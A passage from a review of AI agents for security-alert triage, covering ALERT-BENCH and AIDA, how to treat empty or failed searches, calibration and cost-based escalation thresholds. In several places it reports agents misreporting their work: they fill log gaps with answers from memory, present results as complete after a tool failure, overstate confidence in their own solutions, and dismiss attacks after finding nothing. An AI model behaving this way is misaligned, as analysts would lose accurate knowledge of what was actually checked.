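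AIDR gave the correct risk level for 94.2% of alerts, compared with 90.1% for a model trained to write 8 to 15 steps. It also took 2.31 seconds per alert instead of 3.89. However, AIDR used separate models for different kinds of attack. With a single model instead, accuracy fell to 88.5%, slightly below the model with long reasoning. The specialised models therefore seem to explain AIDR's higher accuracy, and short reasoning by itself may slightly reduce accuracy.

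The paper gives conflicting figures for how much text AIDR saves. The abstract reports 68% fewer tokens, but the results table shows 29% fewer. The long explanations averaged 210 tokens, or about 160 words, so the short ones were between about 50 and 110 words. Either way, an analyst would save well under a minute of reading per alert. Checking the evidence takes much longer, so a link to each record would probably save more time than cutting the text further.

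The shortening method can also make mistakes harder to find. All the steps explain an answer that was fixed in advance, so they probably contain little evidence against it. An analyst could read three convincing reasons without learning about the new laptop.

Zhao and colleagues write that short explanations increase analysts' confidence. That would be harmful whenever the verdict is wrong. They report no test with analysts, and Phan and colleagues didn't test DeepFaith on readers either.

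Kim and Hwang had 51 analysts and other staff read and rate one report produced by the system. About 90% agreed that its presentation made it checkable, but only 63% agreed that it helped them detect errors or overstatements, the lowest result of any question. They all rated the same report, so their answers don't show whether a card is better for readers than raw data. They also gave only their opinions and didn't have to find an actual error.

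## Showing what was not found or not checked: ALERT-BENCH and AIDA

An analyst who reads "no further suspicious activity found" on a triage card can't tell whether the agent searched a complete log, searched the wrong ten-minute window, or got an error message. While building ALERT-BENCH (October 2026), a test of alert triage, Tsegai and colleagues found that agents also misread their own empty searches. They then designed AIDA to correct the failures they had seen.

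### How five agent designs missed attacks

In ALERT-BENCH, an agent receives one alert and must search a working SIEM for everything else before escalating or dismissing the alert. The benchmark replays four days of logs from a public dataset that marks which events belonged to an attack. Its sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related.

They tested five common agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

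| Design | Searches allowed | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 3 | Searches, then decides in a single pass |
| ReAct | 5 | Uses each result to choose the next search |
| Self-Consistency | 15 | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict |
| Self-Refine | 7 | Investigates, criticises its own decision and revises it |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | 10 | Investigates, answers its own checking questions and revises |

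Every design missed a large share of the attack alerts. Direct-Prompt, which was the simplest and used the least text, did best but still dismissed 40.4% of them. CoVe used more than six times as much text per alert and dismissed 70.2%.

Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing, and the fifth, Direct-Prompt, dismissed 80%.

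These attacks may have been harder to recognise, so the pattern doesn't prove that empty searches caused the dismissals. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar numbers (85 and 79) of the 120 attack alerts for which both found records. ReAct did worse overall largely because its searches more often found no records.

Reviewing the decision didn't help. Self-Refine changed its decision on 95 alerts, fixing 16 wrong decisions and breaking 79 correct ones. In 74 of those 95 cases, it retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the ones it already had. Its errors were mostly false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. CoVe missed more attacks instead. It fixed 25 decisions and broke 132, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

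The agents also did no more work before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although a dismissed alert may never be reviewed again. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is well behind current models, but newer ones also stop too early. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models on tasks such as issuing refunds. In 175 cases, the agent had to investigate, establish why it should not act, and then take no action, which is much like properly dismissing an alert. The best of ten configurations succeeded in 72.6% of these cases. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 59% to 66%, depending on the software that ran them.

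### Why an empty search is weak evidence

How much an empty search should reassure anyone depends on how likely the log was to record the attack in the first place. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let *p* be the probability of an attack before the search, and *d* the probability that the search would find a record if there was an attack. If harmless activity never produces such a record, the probability of an attack after an empty search is

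*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

Suppose the agent investigating the finance laptop thinks there is a 10% chance that someone used certutil to prepare files for theft. It searches the company's web gateway log for uploads to unfamiliar sites and finds none. If nearly all the laptop's traffic passes through the gateway, the log might record such a theft 90% of the time. The probability then falls to about 1% (0.01 / 0.91), and dismissing the alert looks reasonable.

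If the employee works mostly from home and the laptop bypasses the gateway, the log might record only 20% of thefts. The same empty result then lowers the probability of theft to 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8%. The report would contain "No suspicious uploads found" in both cases.

Another empty search is further evidence against theft only if it covers something new. If a second source would independently record 20% of thefts, an empty search of it lowers the probability of theft from 8% to 6.6%. Searching the gateway log again with different keywords barely changes that probability if the laptop's traffic never reached the gateway. ReAct's decisions didn't reflect this. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty searches.

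The formula also assumes that harmless activity leaves no matching records. When an agent searches for something that both attacks and harmless activity leave behind, such as other alerts from the same machine, an empty result may be equally likely in either case and so doesn't help tell them apart. This seems to have happened in ALERT-BENCH. Across the five designs, 18.8% of investigations of attack alerts and 18.3% of investigations of harmless ones ended in a dismissal with no records found. Of the 1,148 alerts dismissed this way, 211 (18.4%) were attack-related, close to the 18.0% share of attack alerts in the whole sample, so these dismissals were about as accurate as dismissing alerts at random.

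Nobody knows *d* precisely for a real log. A SOC can estimate it by running harmless simulations of an attack and counting how often the log records them. Without a number, the report can still describe the coverage in words, for example "The gateway records traffic only when the laptop is in the office".

### Four kinds of missing evidence

An empty search is at least some evidence that no attack happened if the log would probably have recorded one, but a search that never ran is no evidence. A display should therefore distinguish four states, which the table illustrates with the finance laptop.

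| State | Example | Effect on the probability of an attack | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and empty | The gateway log shows no uploads between 02:00 and 04:00 | Lowers it, by an amount that depends on coverage | Check that the search was wide enough |
| Query failed | The search for programs started on the laptop timed out | None | Run it again |
| Source not collected | The SOC keeps no record of files copied to USB drives | None | Examine the laptop or ask the employee |
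| Not searched | The agent didn't look at the account's email | None | Decide whether to search |

The triage card in the previous section listed several of these under one heading, "Gaps". That is better than leaving them out, but an analyst would have to read each entry closely to see which gaps a new search could fill.

Ordinary software should assign the states where it can. In AIDA, a component called the Executor runs every search without a language model and marks each one in the evidence ledger as records found, no records found, or a failed call. The other two states need extra information. To report that a source isn't collected, the software needs a list of the logs the SOC keeps, and to report that something wasn't searched, it needs a list of the searches each type of alert calls for.

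Some failures look like ordinary results. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) points out that a search tool with an outdated index still returns text, but the text isn't useful. Similarly, a log source that stopped sending data last week would return "no records" without any error. Counting all records from the machine for the same period can catch this. If a busy laptop has none, the log is probably missing and the state should be "not collected".

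A search can also succeed but return only some of the matching records. In the tests for *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), search tools returned at most five results. The tools' instructions mentioned the limit, but a model that received five calendar events would treat them as the full list. If a log search hits such a limit, the display should mark the result as incomplete, because the relevant record may be among those left out.

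Telling the model that a search failed may not be enough to make it say it doesn't know the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the answers to general-knowledge questions from a collection of Wikipedia articles and varied what the search tool returned. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it didn't know 25% of the time when it received an empty list. This rose to 34% when the tool explained that the collection might lack the information, and to 70% when the tool also suggested trying another search or answering "unknown".

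The stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, admitted it less than 8% of the time with any of these messages. They mostly answered from memory, and were often right. A triage agent could fill a gap in the logs with general knowledge in the same way, so the software should show the analyst the state of each search directly, whatever the model writes.

The model's text still has to agree with those states. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should not act, has a suitable rule for when an essential tool fails. The agent passes if it reports the failure or labels the parts of its output that the failure makes unverifiable, but not if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete.

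### How AIDA checks a dismissal

AIDA splits an investigation among several agents. One example from Tsegai and colleagues starts with an alert about a successful email login from inside the company.

An agent called the Strategist chooses up to five searches per round and must then propose a decision. Here it found seven logins to the same account in three minutes, concluded that no person would log in that often, and proposed escalating the alert.

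The Adversary then searches for evidence that contradicts the proposal and for missing evidence that could change it. Like Sauron's checking model, it receives the evidence but not the reasoning behind the proposal. Its objections in this case were that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that an email program reconnecting to the server would look the same.

A Judge weighs the proposal and the objection against the evidence. It can decide the case or ask the Strategist for specific further searches, for up to three rounds. To dismiss an alert, the Judge needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. It correctly dismissed the login alert.

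With GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), about 12 of which were false alarms, while the five earlier designs escalated 8.5% to 14.0%. It averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The challenge and the Judge don't seem to explain why AIDA missed so few attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and each time it removed a false alarm. It never rescued an attack that the Strategist had proposed to dismiss. It also never asked for another round of searches, so this test provides no evidence about whether further rounds help. (In smaller tests with other models, further rounds fixed seven decisions and broke none with GPT-OSS 120B, but fixed 18 and broke 33 with Llama 3.1 8B.)

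A test on 300 of the alerts supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50 of 54 attack alerts. The full system raised one false alarm, compared with five for the Strategist alone, but used more than five times as much text.

The improvement in missed attacks therefore probably comes from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions describe dismissing an alert as the riskier decision and tell it to try other search terms and time periods when it finds little. They also warn that for scans and one-step events, the alert may be the only sign of an attack. Only ten of AIDA's 225 investigations of attack alerts included an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for the earlier designs, but four of those ten missed the attack.

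A SOC could adopt similar instructions without building the rest of AIDA. But the researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, so they may work better on this attack than on most others.

### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The sample is much easier to classify than its size suggests, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts. One rule detects a web server's "400" error, and the other detects repeated errors of this kind from the same source.

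A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed everything else would miss five attack alerts (2.2%) and raise no false alarms, without running any searches. Its F1 score would be 0.989, compared with 0.958 for AIDA and 0.744 for Direct-Prompt.

Comparing this filter with the agents is unfair because the filter relies on knowing the answers in advance. It would also be useless in most companies, where broken links and faulty software cause the same errors. But it shows that a high score on ALERT-BENCH doesn't require a good investigation, and that the benchmark doesn't test the harder task of telling a malicious web error from a harmless one.

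AIDA missed four of the five other attack alerts: all three that came from a scan of network services and one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to judge AIDA by, but they are the only attack alerts in the sample that don't involve scanning a website.

The benchmark also counts alerts rather than attacks, so the 40.4% doesn't mean that four attacks in ten would go unnoticed. In one stage of the attack, the intruder guessed the names of folders on a web server, which produced 126 alerts. An agent that dismissed half of them would score poorly, although the other half would still have alerted the SOC.

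AIDA's results on a second scenario from the same dataset are somewhat reassuring. The scenario included password cracking and data theft, and only 20 of its 337 alerts were attack-related. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms. For the one it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once, found only the original alert, and proposed dismissing it. The Adversary and the Judge agreed because they saw the same incomplete evidence.

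Scoring the facts an agent adds, as well as its verdict, would expose a filter on rule numbers, because the filter would add none. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, warn that an agent can do well at triage by learning which types of alert are usually real, without examining any evidence. Their benchmark of 794 simulated cloud incidents therefore also counts the relevant facts an agent finds that were not in the alert. Their own agent, built at Amazon Web Services, recognised 97.1% of real attacks but reported only 41.9% of the facts that a thorough investigation should have added. The scoring matched facts by their wording and may have missed some that the agent phrased differently, but the agent's verdicts were still much better than its investigations.

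No analysts took part in the tests of ALERT-BENCH or AIDA. Tsegai and colleagues suggest that AIDA's ledger could show analysts which questions remain open, but they leave it to future work to test whether the ledger would save analysts time or help them overrule a wrong verdict.

### The cost of an "uncertain" verdict

AIDA's Judge has to choose between escalating and dismissing by the final round. Other systems can also answer "uncertain", which is more honest when evidence is missing but gives analysts more work.

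Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a workflow in which one call to a language model picks searches from a short list, another summarises the results, and a third gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. They used half an hour of logs from an attack on a web server and half an hour from a quiet period. Each of four models investigated both periods 100 times, starting from an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour".

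| Model | Attack: malicious | Attack: uncertain | Attack: benign | Quiet: malicious | Quiet: uncertain | Quiet: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 6% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 15% | 4% | 0% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but never judged the quiet period harmless. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* notes that this would send every false alarm to a person. If a SOC received 990 harmless alerts a day, all similar to the quiet period, analysts would have to review all 990 with GPT-5-mini, about 475 with Gemma and about 109 with Claude 3 Haiku.

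Eilertsen and colleagues argue that avoiding wrong verdicts matters more than avoiding uncertain ones. That makes sense if uncertain verdicts prevent missed attacks, but in this test GPT-5-mini's caution prevented no more misses than Claude 3 Haiku's approach, since neither model ever called the attack benign. The test covered only one attack and one quiet period, so it can't show how often either model would be uncertain about other alerts.

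A verdict of "uncertain" can still be better than a wrong one. When the models received only the alert and a brief summary of the logs, none of the 400 runs on the attack period ended in a "malicious" verdict. The paper's text describes these verdicts as benign, but its results table lists 264 of the 400 as uncertain. A SOC that sends uncertain cases to an analyst would have had a chance to correct about two-thirds of these failures.

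An uncertain verdict should come with the outcome of each search and the one check most likely to settle the case, because these reduce the work left for the analyst. An analyst who can see that two searches came back empty and a third timed out can start by rerunning the third. If the report contains only the word "uncertain", the analyst has to investigate from scratch and has wasted time reading it.

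### Suggesting what to look at next

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information to examine for a given alert. The assistant learns from records of earlier investigations. In this study, software carried out those investigations because the researchers had no suitable records from human analysts.

Thirteen people tried the assistant, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before. Each person classified 12 network alerts by type of attack, four under each of three conditions. The assistant showed evidence for and against each type but didn't recommend an answer.

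| Information shown | Correct answers | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only what ContextBuddy selected | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| ContextBuddy's selection, with the option to see everything | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

People did much better with the selection alone, and beat the software's accuracy of 75.0%. The advantage disappeared when they could also open the rest of the data. Participants said that on difficult alerts the full data and the selection pointed to different answers, and they didn't know which to believe.

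The option to see everything always came last, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. Each percentage is based on only 52 answers. Experienced analysts might also make better use of the extra data. The study is reasonable evidence that a short selection helps beginners, but it doesn't show that hiding the rest would be safe in a SOC, where the selection might omit the record that contradicts the verdict.

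Even a good suggestion can lead to a worse decision. In simulations with software analysts, ContextBuddy improved overall accuracy, but in about 15 cases an analyst changed a correct answer after seeing the extra information. In four of those cases, the analyst dismissed a real attack.

For the finance laptop, a card could put one suggestion at the top, such as "Search the gateway log for uploads after 02:00", and list the other unsearched sources below it. The analyst would know where to start and could still see what the agent had not checked.

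## Showing confidence when errors have unequal costs

Agents often attach a number to a verdict, such as "95% benign". To use that number, an analyst needs to know whether such verdicts are right that often, and how small the chance of an attack must be before dismissing the alert makes sense. That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Testing whether stated confidence is accurate

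If an agent is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and so are about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence. A SOC can test this by running the agent on old alerts whose correct verdicts are already known. The table shows invented results for ten alerts.

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Alerts | Correct verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
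| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% |

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch with three formulas. The simplest, the calibration gap, is the average confidence minus the share of correct verdicts. Here it is 75% minus 70%, or five percentage points. The gap is small only because the agent was too confident about five alerts and not confident enough about the other five, and these errors partly cancel in the average.

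Expected calibration error (ECE) stops such errors from cancelling out. It groups alerts with similar confidence, measures the size of the gap in each group, and averages these sizes, giving larger groups more weight. The gaps here are 30 and 20 points, so the ECE is 0.25.

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over individual verdicts, where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a correct verdict adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten alerts average 0.265, which is worse than the 0.25 an agent would score by giving no information and stating 50% every time.

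Ten alerts are too few to test calibration reliably. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would have about an 8% chance of getting three or fewer of its five 90%-confidence verdicts right.

For its probabilities to be useful, a well-calibrated agent also has to rank alerts well, giving higher probabilities to real attacks than to harmless activity. If 1% of a SOC's alerts are attack-related, an agent that gives every alert a 1% chance of attack is perfectly calibrated, but analysts couldn't use its numbers to decide which alerts to open.

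### How well language models judge their own answers

On short questions, the best models are fairly well calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been in a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score about 0.19, and five models did worse. The lowest-ranked was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested.

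Agents are much worse at judging long tasks than quiz questions, and an investigation is more like a long task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 100 programming tasks, and other agents running on the same model estimated whether each solution would work.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
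| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the share of failed solutions that they rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. With GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so the agent got no better at telling them apart.

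For that model, adjusting the original estimates to fit known outcomes worked better than bug hunting, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30. But the original estimates barely separated good solutions from bad ones, so most of the adjusted estimates are probably close to 35%. They would be accurate on average but would help little in choosing which solutions to check.

A newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, was also badly overconfident but better at ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked it to list unsolved mathematical problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 valid problems, it gave itself an average chance of 62% and solved nine (10%). It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). Letting the model choose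 the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse, since the list would tend to include problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. The ranking result is also uncertain because there were only nine successes.

The closest test to security work is in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025), which had GPT-4o, an older model, extract details such as attackers' names from long threat reports. The paper measured the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, which may differ from the confidence it would state if asked. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 depending on the type of detail. Further training on similar reports increased the error for three of the four types.

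Better confidence estimates may be possible. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain fairly accurate internal information about whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state is nearly unrelated to it. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) instead used a small separate model to calculate confidence from the record of an agent's whole run, and this method beat others across eight benchmarks. A SOC could try the same approach with signals from its evidence ledger, such as how many searches failed.

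None of these studies tested verdicts on alerts. Until one does, a SOC should treat an agent's percentage as a score for sorting alerts and use its own closed cases to find out what the score means.

### When to escalate an alert

Suppose a false escalation costs *F* and a missed attack costs *M*, and let *p* be the probability that the alert is part of an attack. Dismissing the alert has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, because it does harm only if there is an attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it wastes time only if the activity is harmless. Escalating is cheaper when

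*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false escalation costs 1 and a missed attack costs 50, the analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1/51 (about 2%) chance of being an attack. An alert that is "95% benign" has a 5% chance of being an attack, so the analyst should escalate it. Dismissing it has an expected cost of 2.5 (0.05 × 50), compared with 0.95 (0.95 × 1) for escalating it.

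The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that whoever receives the alert will recognise the attack. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) uses a slightly different rule, in which sending a help-desk ticket to a person always costs 1, even if the person was needed. A wrong automatic decision costs 5, so software should handle a ticket only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. For the alert, this rule gives a threshold of exactly 2%, so the choice of rule hardly matters when the costs are this unequal.

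The choice of costs matters much more. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false escalation, the threshold is 9%, and if it costs 500 times as much, the threshold is 0.2%. If a false escalation wastes half an hour, a ratio of 50 equates a missed attack to only 25 hours of work, which is less cautious than the ratio may sound. But an attack that sets off 100 alerts doesn't go unnoticed just because someone dismissed one of them. Managers should set the ratio, and probably use a higher one for alerts that are likely to be the only sign of an attack.

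With a threshold this low, small errors in calibration can reverse the decision. An agent that gives a 1% chance of attack when the true figure is 4% is off by only three points, but it dismisses an alert it should have escalated. To check for this, a SOC can investigate a random sample of the alerts its agent would dismiss. If it finds no attacks among 150 of them, it can be about 95% sure that the true rate is below 2%, but if it finds one, it needs a larger sample.

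The rule can also produce more escalations than a team can handle. Suppose 300 of a day's alerts are above 2% but analysts have time for 100. They should start with the highest probabilities, and for that purpose the ranking matters more than the exact numbers. The SOC should record the other 200 as unreviewed, because calling them benign would hide the staffing problem.

### A display built around unequal costs

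*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, by Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), builds this rule into the display. An analyst would see a calibrated probability that the alert is malicious, an uncertainty label (low, medium or high), and a recommendation to escalate or close the alert. The recommendation depends on the cost threshold, which is about 9% because Chowdhury and Tanvir set the cost of a missed attack at ten times that of a false escalation.

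They tested the idea on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic, and treated each record as one alert. Two conventional classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, supplied the probabilities. The test had no analysts. Instead, each display had a fixed rule that stood in for how an analyst might respond to it:

- With only a label, the simulated analyst escalated alerts at 50% or higher.
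- With uncalibrated confidence, the simulated analyst escalated alerts at 70% or higher, on the assumption that people would wait for a high number.
- With the proposed display, the simulated analyst escalated alerts at about 9% or higher.

| Classifier | Display | Missed attacks | False escalations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
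| Logistic regression | Uncalibrated confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Proposed | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Label only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Uncalibrated confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Proposed | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The proposed display had by far the lowest cost, but this was almost inevitable because lowering the threshold from 50% to 9% means escalating more alerts, and the cost formula counts each missed attack ten times. The results show how much the wrong threshold can raise the cost, but not whether analysts would follow a better one. They also don't show whether calibrated numbers would help analysts, because the test changed the calibration and the threshold together.

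Chowdhury and Tanvir include a safety rule that never changes a decision. It escalates any alert with high uncertainty, even if its probability is below the 9% threshold, but they define high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, which is already well above the threshold. The rule could only have an effect if the uncertain band were around 9%. They also describe the uncalibrated display as worse than the label alone, but with the random forest, the display had a slightly lower total cost than the label.

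The paper includes a plan for a study in which 40 people (25 students and 15 security practitioners) would each triage the same alerts with all three displays. Chowdhury and Tanvir leave the study to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

Even so, the central idea is easy to adopt. A card that reads "95% benign" can lead an analyst to close the alert. Changing the text to "5% chance of attack, above the 2% limit for dismissal" keeps the same estimate and makes it clear that the alert should stay open.

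### Likelihood and the strength of the evidence

An estimate of a 5% chance of attack can come from a thorough investigation or from hardly any. US intelligence analysts face the same problem. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires them to describe both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement. The directive belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies and approved the standards again in June 2023, according to its page on *IC Analytic Standards*.

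Likelihood is how probable an event is, which analysts express with one of seven terms, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Confidence depends on the information behind the judgement, including how much there is and how good the sources are. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

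Separating likelihood from confidence hasn't ended the confusion. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, calls for serious thought about refining or replacing confidence levels, but doesn't choose between doing so, keeping them with clearer guidance, and changing nothing. Agencies disagreed about what the levels meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. The same facts also affect both likelihood and confidence. The paper gives an invented example in which analysts judge with low confidence that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour. It calls the combination nonsensical, since analysts with such poor evidence have no grounds for near certainty.

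In triage, though, a low probability of attack can be reasonable even when the evidence is weak, because most alerts are harmless. The table shows two invented certutil alerts with the same probability of attack.

| Field | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack | 1% | 1% |
| Strength of evidence | Strong. The logs show that an approved script ran the command. | Weak. The estimate comes from how rarely this rule detects an attack, and the search of the web gateway log timed out. |
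| Next step | Dismiss | Repeat the gateway search, then decide |

Both alerts are below the 2% threshold, so an analyst who had to decide immediately would dismiss both. But alert B may be worth more work. If a missed attack costs 50, dismissing alert B has an expected cost of 0.5. Running the gateway search first would cut that to 0.05 if the search would reveal 90% of attacks and raise no false alarms. The search is then worth running if it costs less than 0.45, just under half the cost of a false escalation. For alert A, another search would probably find nothing new.

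A card should therefore have one field for the chance of attack and another for the strength of the evidence, with the reasons, including any searches that failed. The chance of attack should be a number, because "almost no chance" covers 1% to 5% and could describe both an alert that an analyst should dismiss and one they should escalate.

Tsegai and colleagues combine the two ideas in AIDA. They instruct the Judge to lower its confidence when evidence is sparse, even if that evidence favours one verdict, and to reserve confidence of 0.8 or higher for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. This is sensible, but it makes the number hard to interpret. A "false positive" verdict with a confidence of 0.6 could mean that the evidence is mixed or sparse. If an analyst read 0.8 as a probability, even a well-supported dismissal would leave a 20% chance of attack, ten times the threshold.

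### How people respond to confidence and recommendations

An older experiment shows that miscalibrated confidence can affect people's decisions. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 70% for a third of the participants and either 60% or 80% for the rest.

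When the AI was overconfident, people adopted its wrong suggestions more often (41% compared with 28%), and its help raised their accuracy by 7 points instead of 12. Only 26% noticed the overconfidence.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants how the AI was miscalibrated and gave them feedback on their answers. Now 74% recognised the overconfidence, and fewer adopted wrong suggestions. But they also rejected more of the correct ones, so their results didn't improve overall. Warning people that an agent is overconfident is therefore a poor substitute for correcting its stated confidence.

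Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation in alert triage. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each handled 16 simulated alerts, four in each format:

- a confidence bar
- a written rationale of two or three sentences
- a counterfactual, which describes what would change the recommendation, for example if the source address were not on a list of known threats
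- a hybrid, which showed a confidence bar and revealed a rationale on request

| Measure | Confidence bar | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

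The accuracy differences between the confidence bar and the two best formats were statistically significant, but the difference between the hybrid and the counterfactual was not. Each percentage comes from only 96 decisions. Every participant used every format in a balanced order, so differences in skill between people can't explain the pattern.

The study still provides little evidence about whether people catch wrong recommendations. Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was wrong or how people did in those cases. If it was usually right, a format that simply persuaded people to agree with it would also have raised their accuracy. The study had no comparison group without explanations. Its "trust calibration" measure is a questionnaire about trust, so a higher score may only mean that people trusted the AI more, whether or not that trust was warranted. Rajhans also works for Palo Alto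 Networks, which sells security software. At best, the study is modest evidence that a percentage alone is less helpful than one with a reason, and some support for the card's "what would change the verdict" field.

Accuracy alone can also hide a change in which mistakes people make. Suppose two analysts each triage 100 attack alerts and 100 harmless ones. One misses 10 attacks and raises 34 false alarms, while the other misses 34 attacks and raises 10 false alarms. Both are right 78% of the time, but if a missed attack costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the second analyst's mistakes cost more than three times as much as the first's.

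Signal detection theory separates an analyst's ability to tell attacks from harmless activity from the amount of evidence they require before calling something an attack. Let *H* be the share of attacks that they recognise and *F* the share of harmless alerts that they wrongly call attacks. The function *Z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Then

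- sensitivity is *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and a higher value means better discrimination
- the criterion is *c* = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], and a lower value means that the analyst requires less evidence.

Both analysts have a sensitivity of about 1.69. Their criteria are −0.43 and +0.43.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures in an experiment with 290 members of the public. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in each set of 16 words. Some had no help, while others had an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group explored the evidence and its uncertainties instead of receiving a recommendation, which the researchers call a hypothesis-driven design. The table shows how far each design moved the criterion compared with no AI.

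| Design | Change in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But participants who saw a recommendation required less evidence to decide that a theme was present, and adding an explanation seemed to strengthen this effect. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle did better, but the amount of evidence they required was no more stable.

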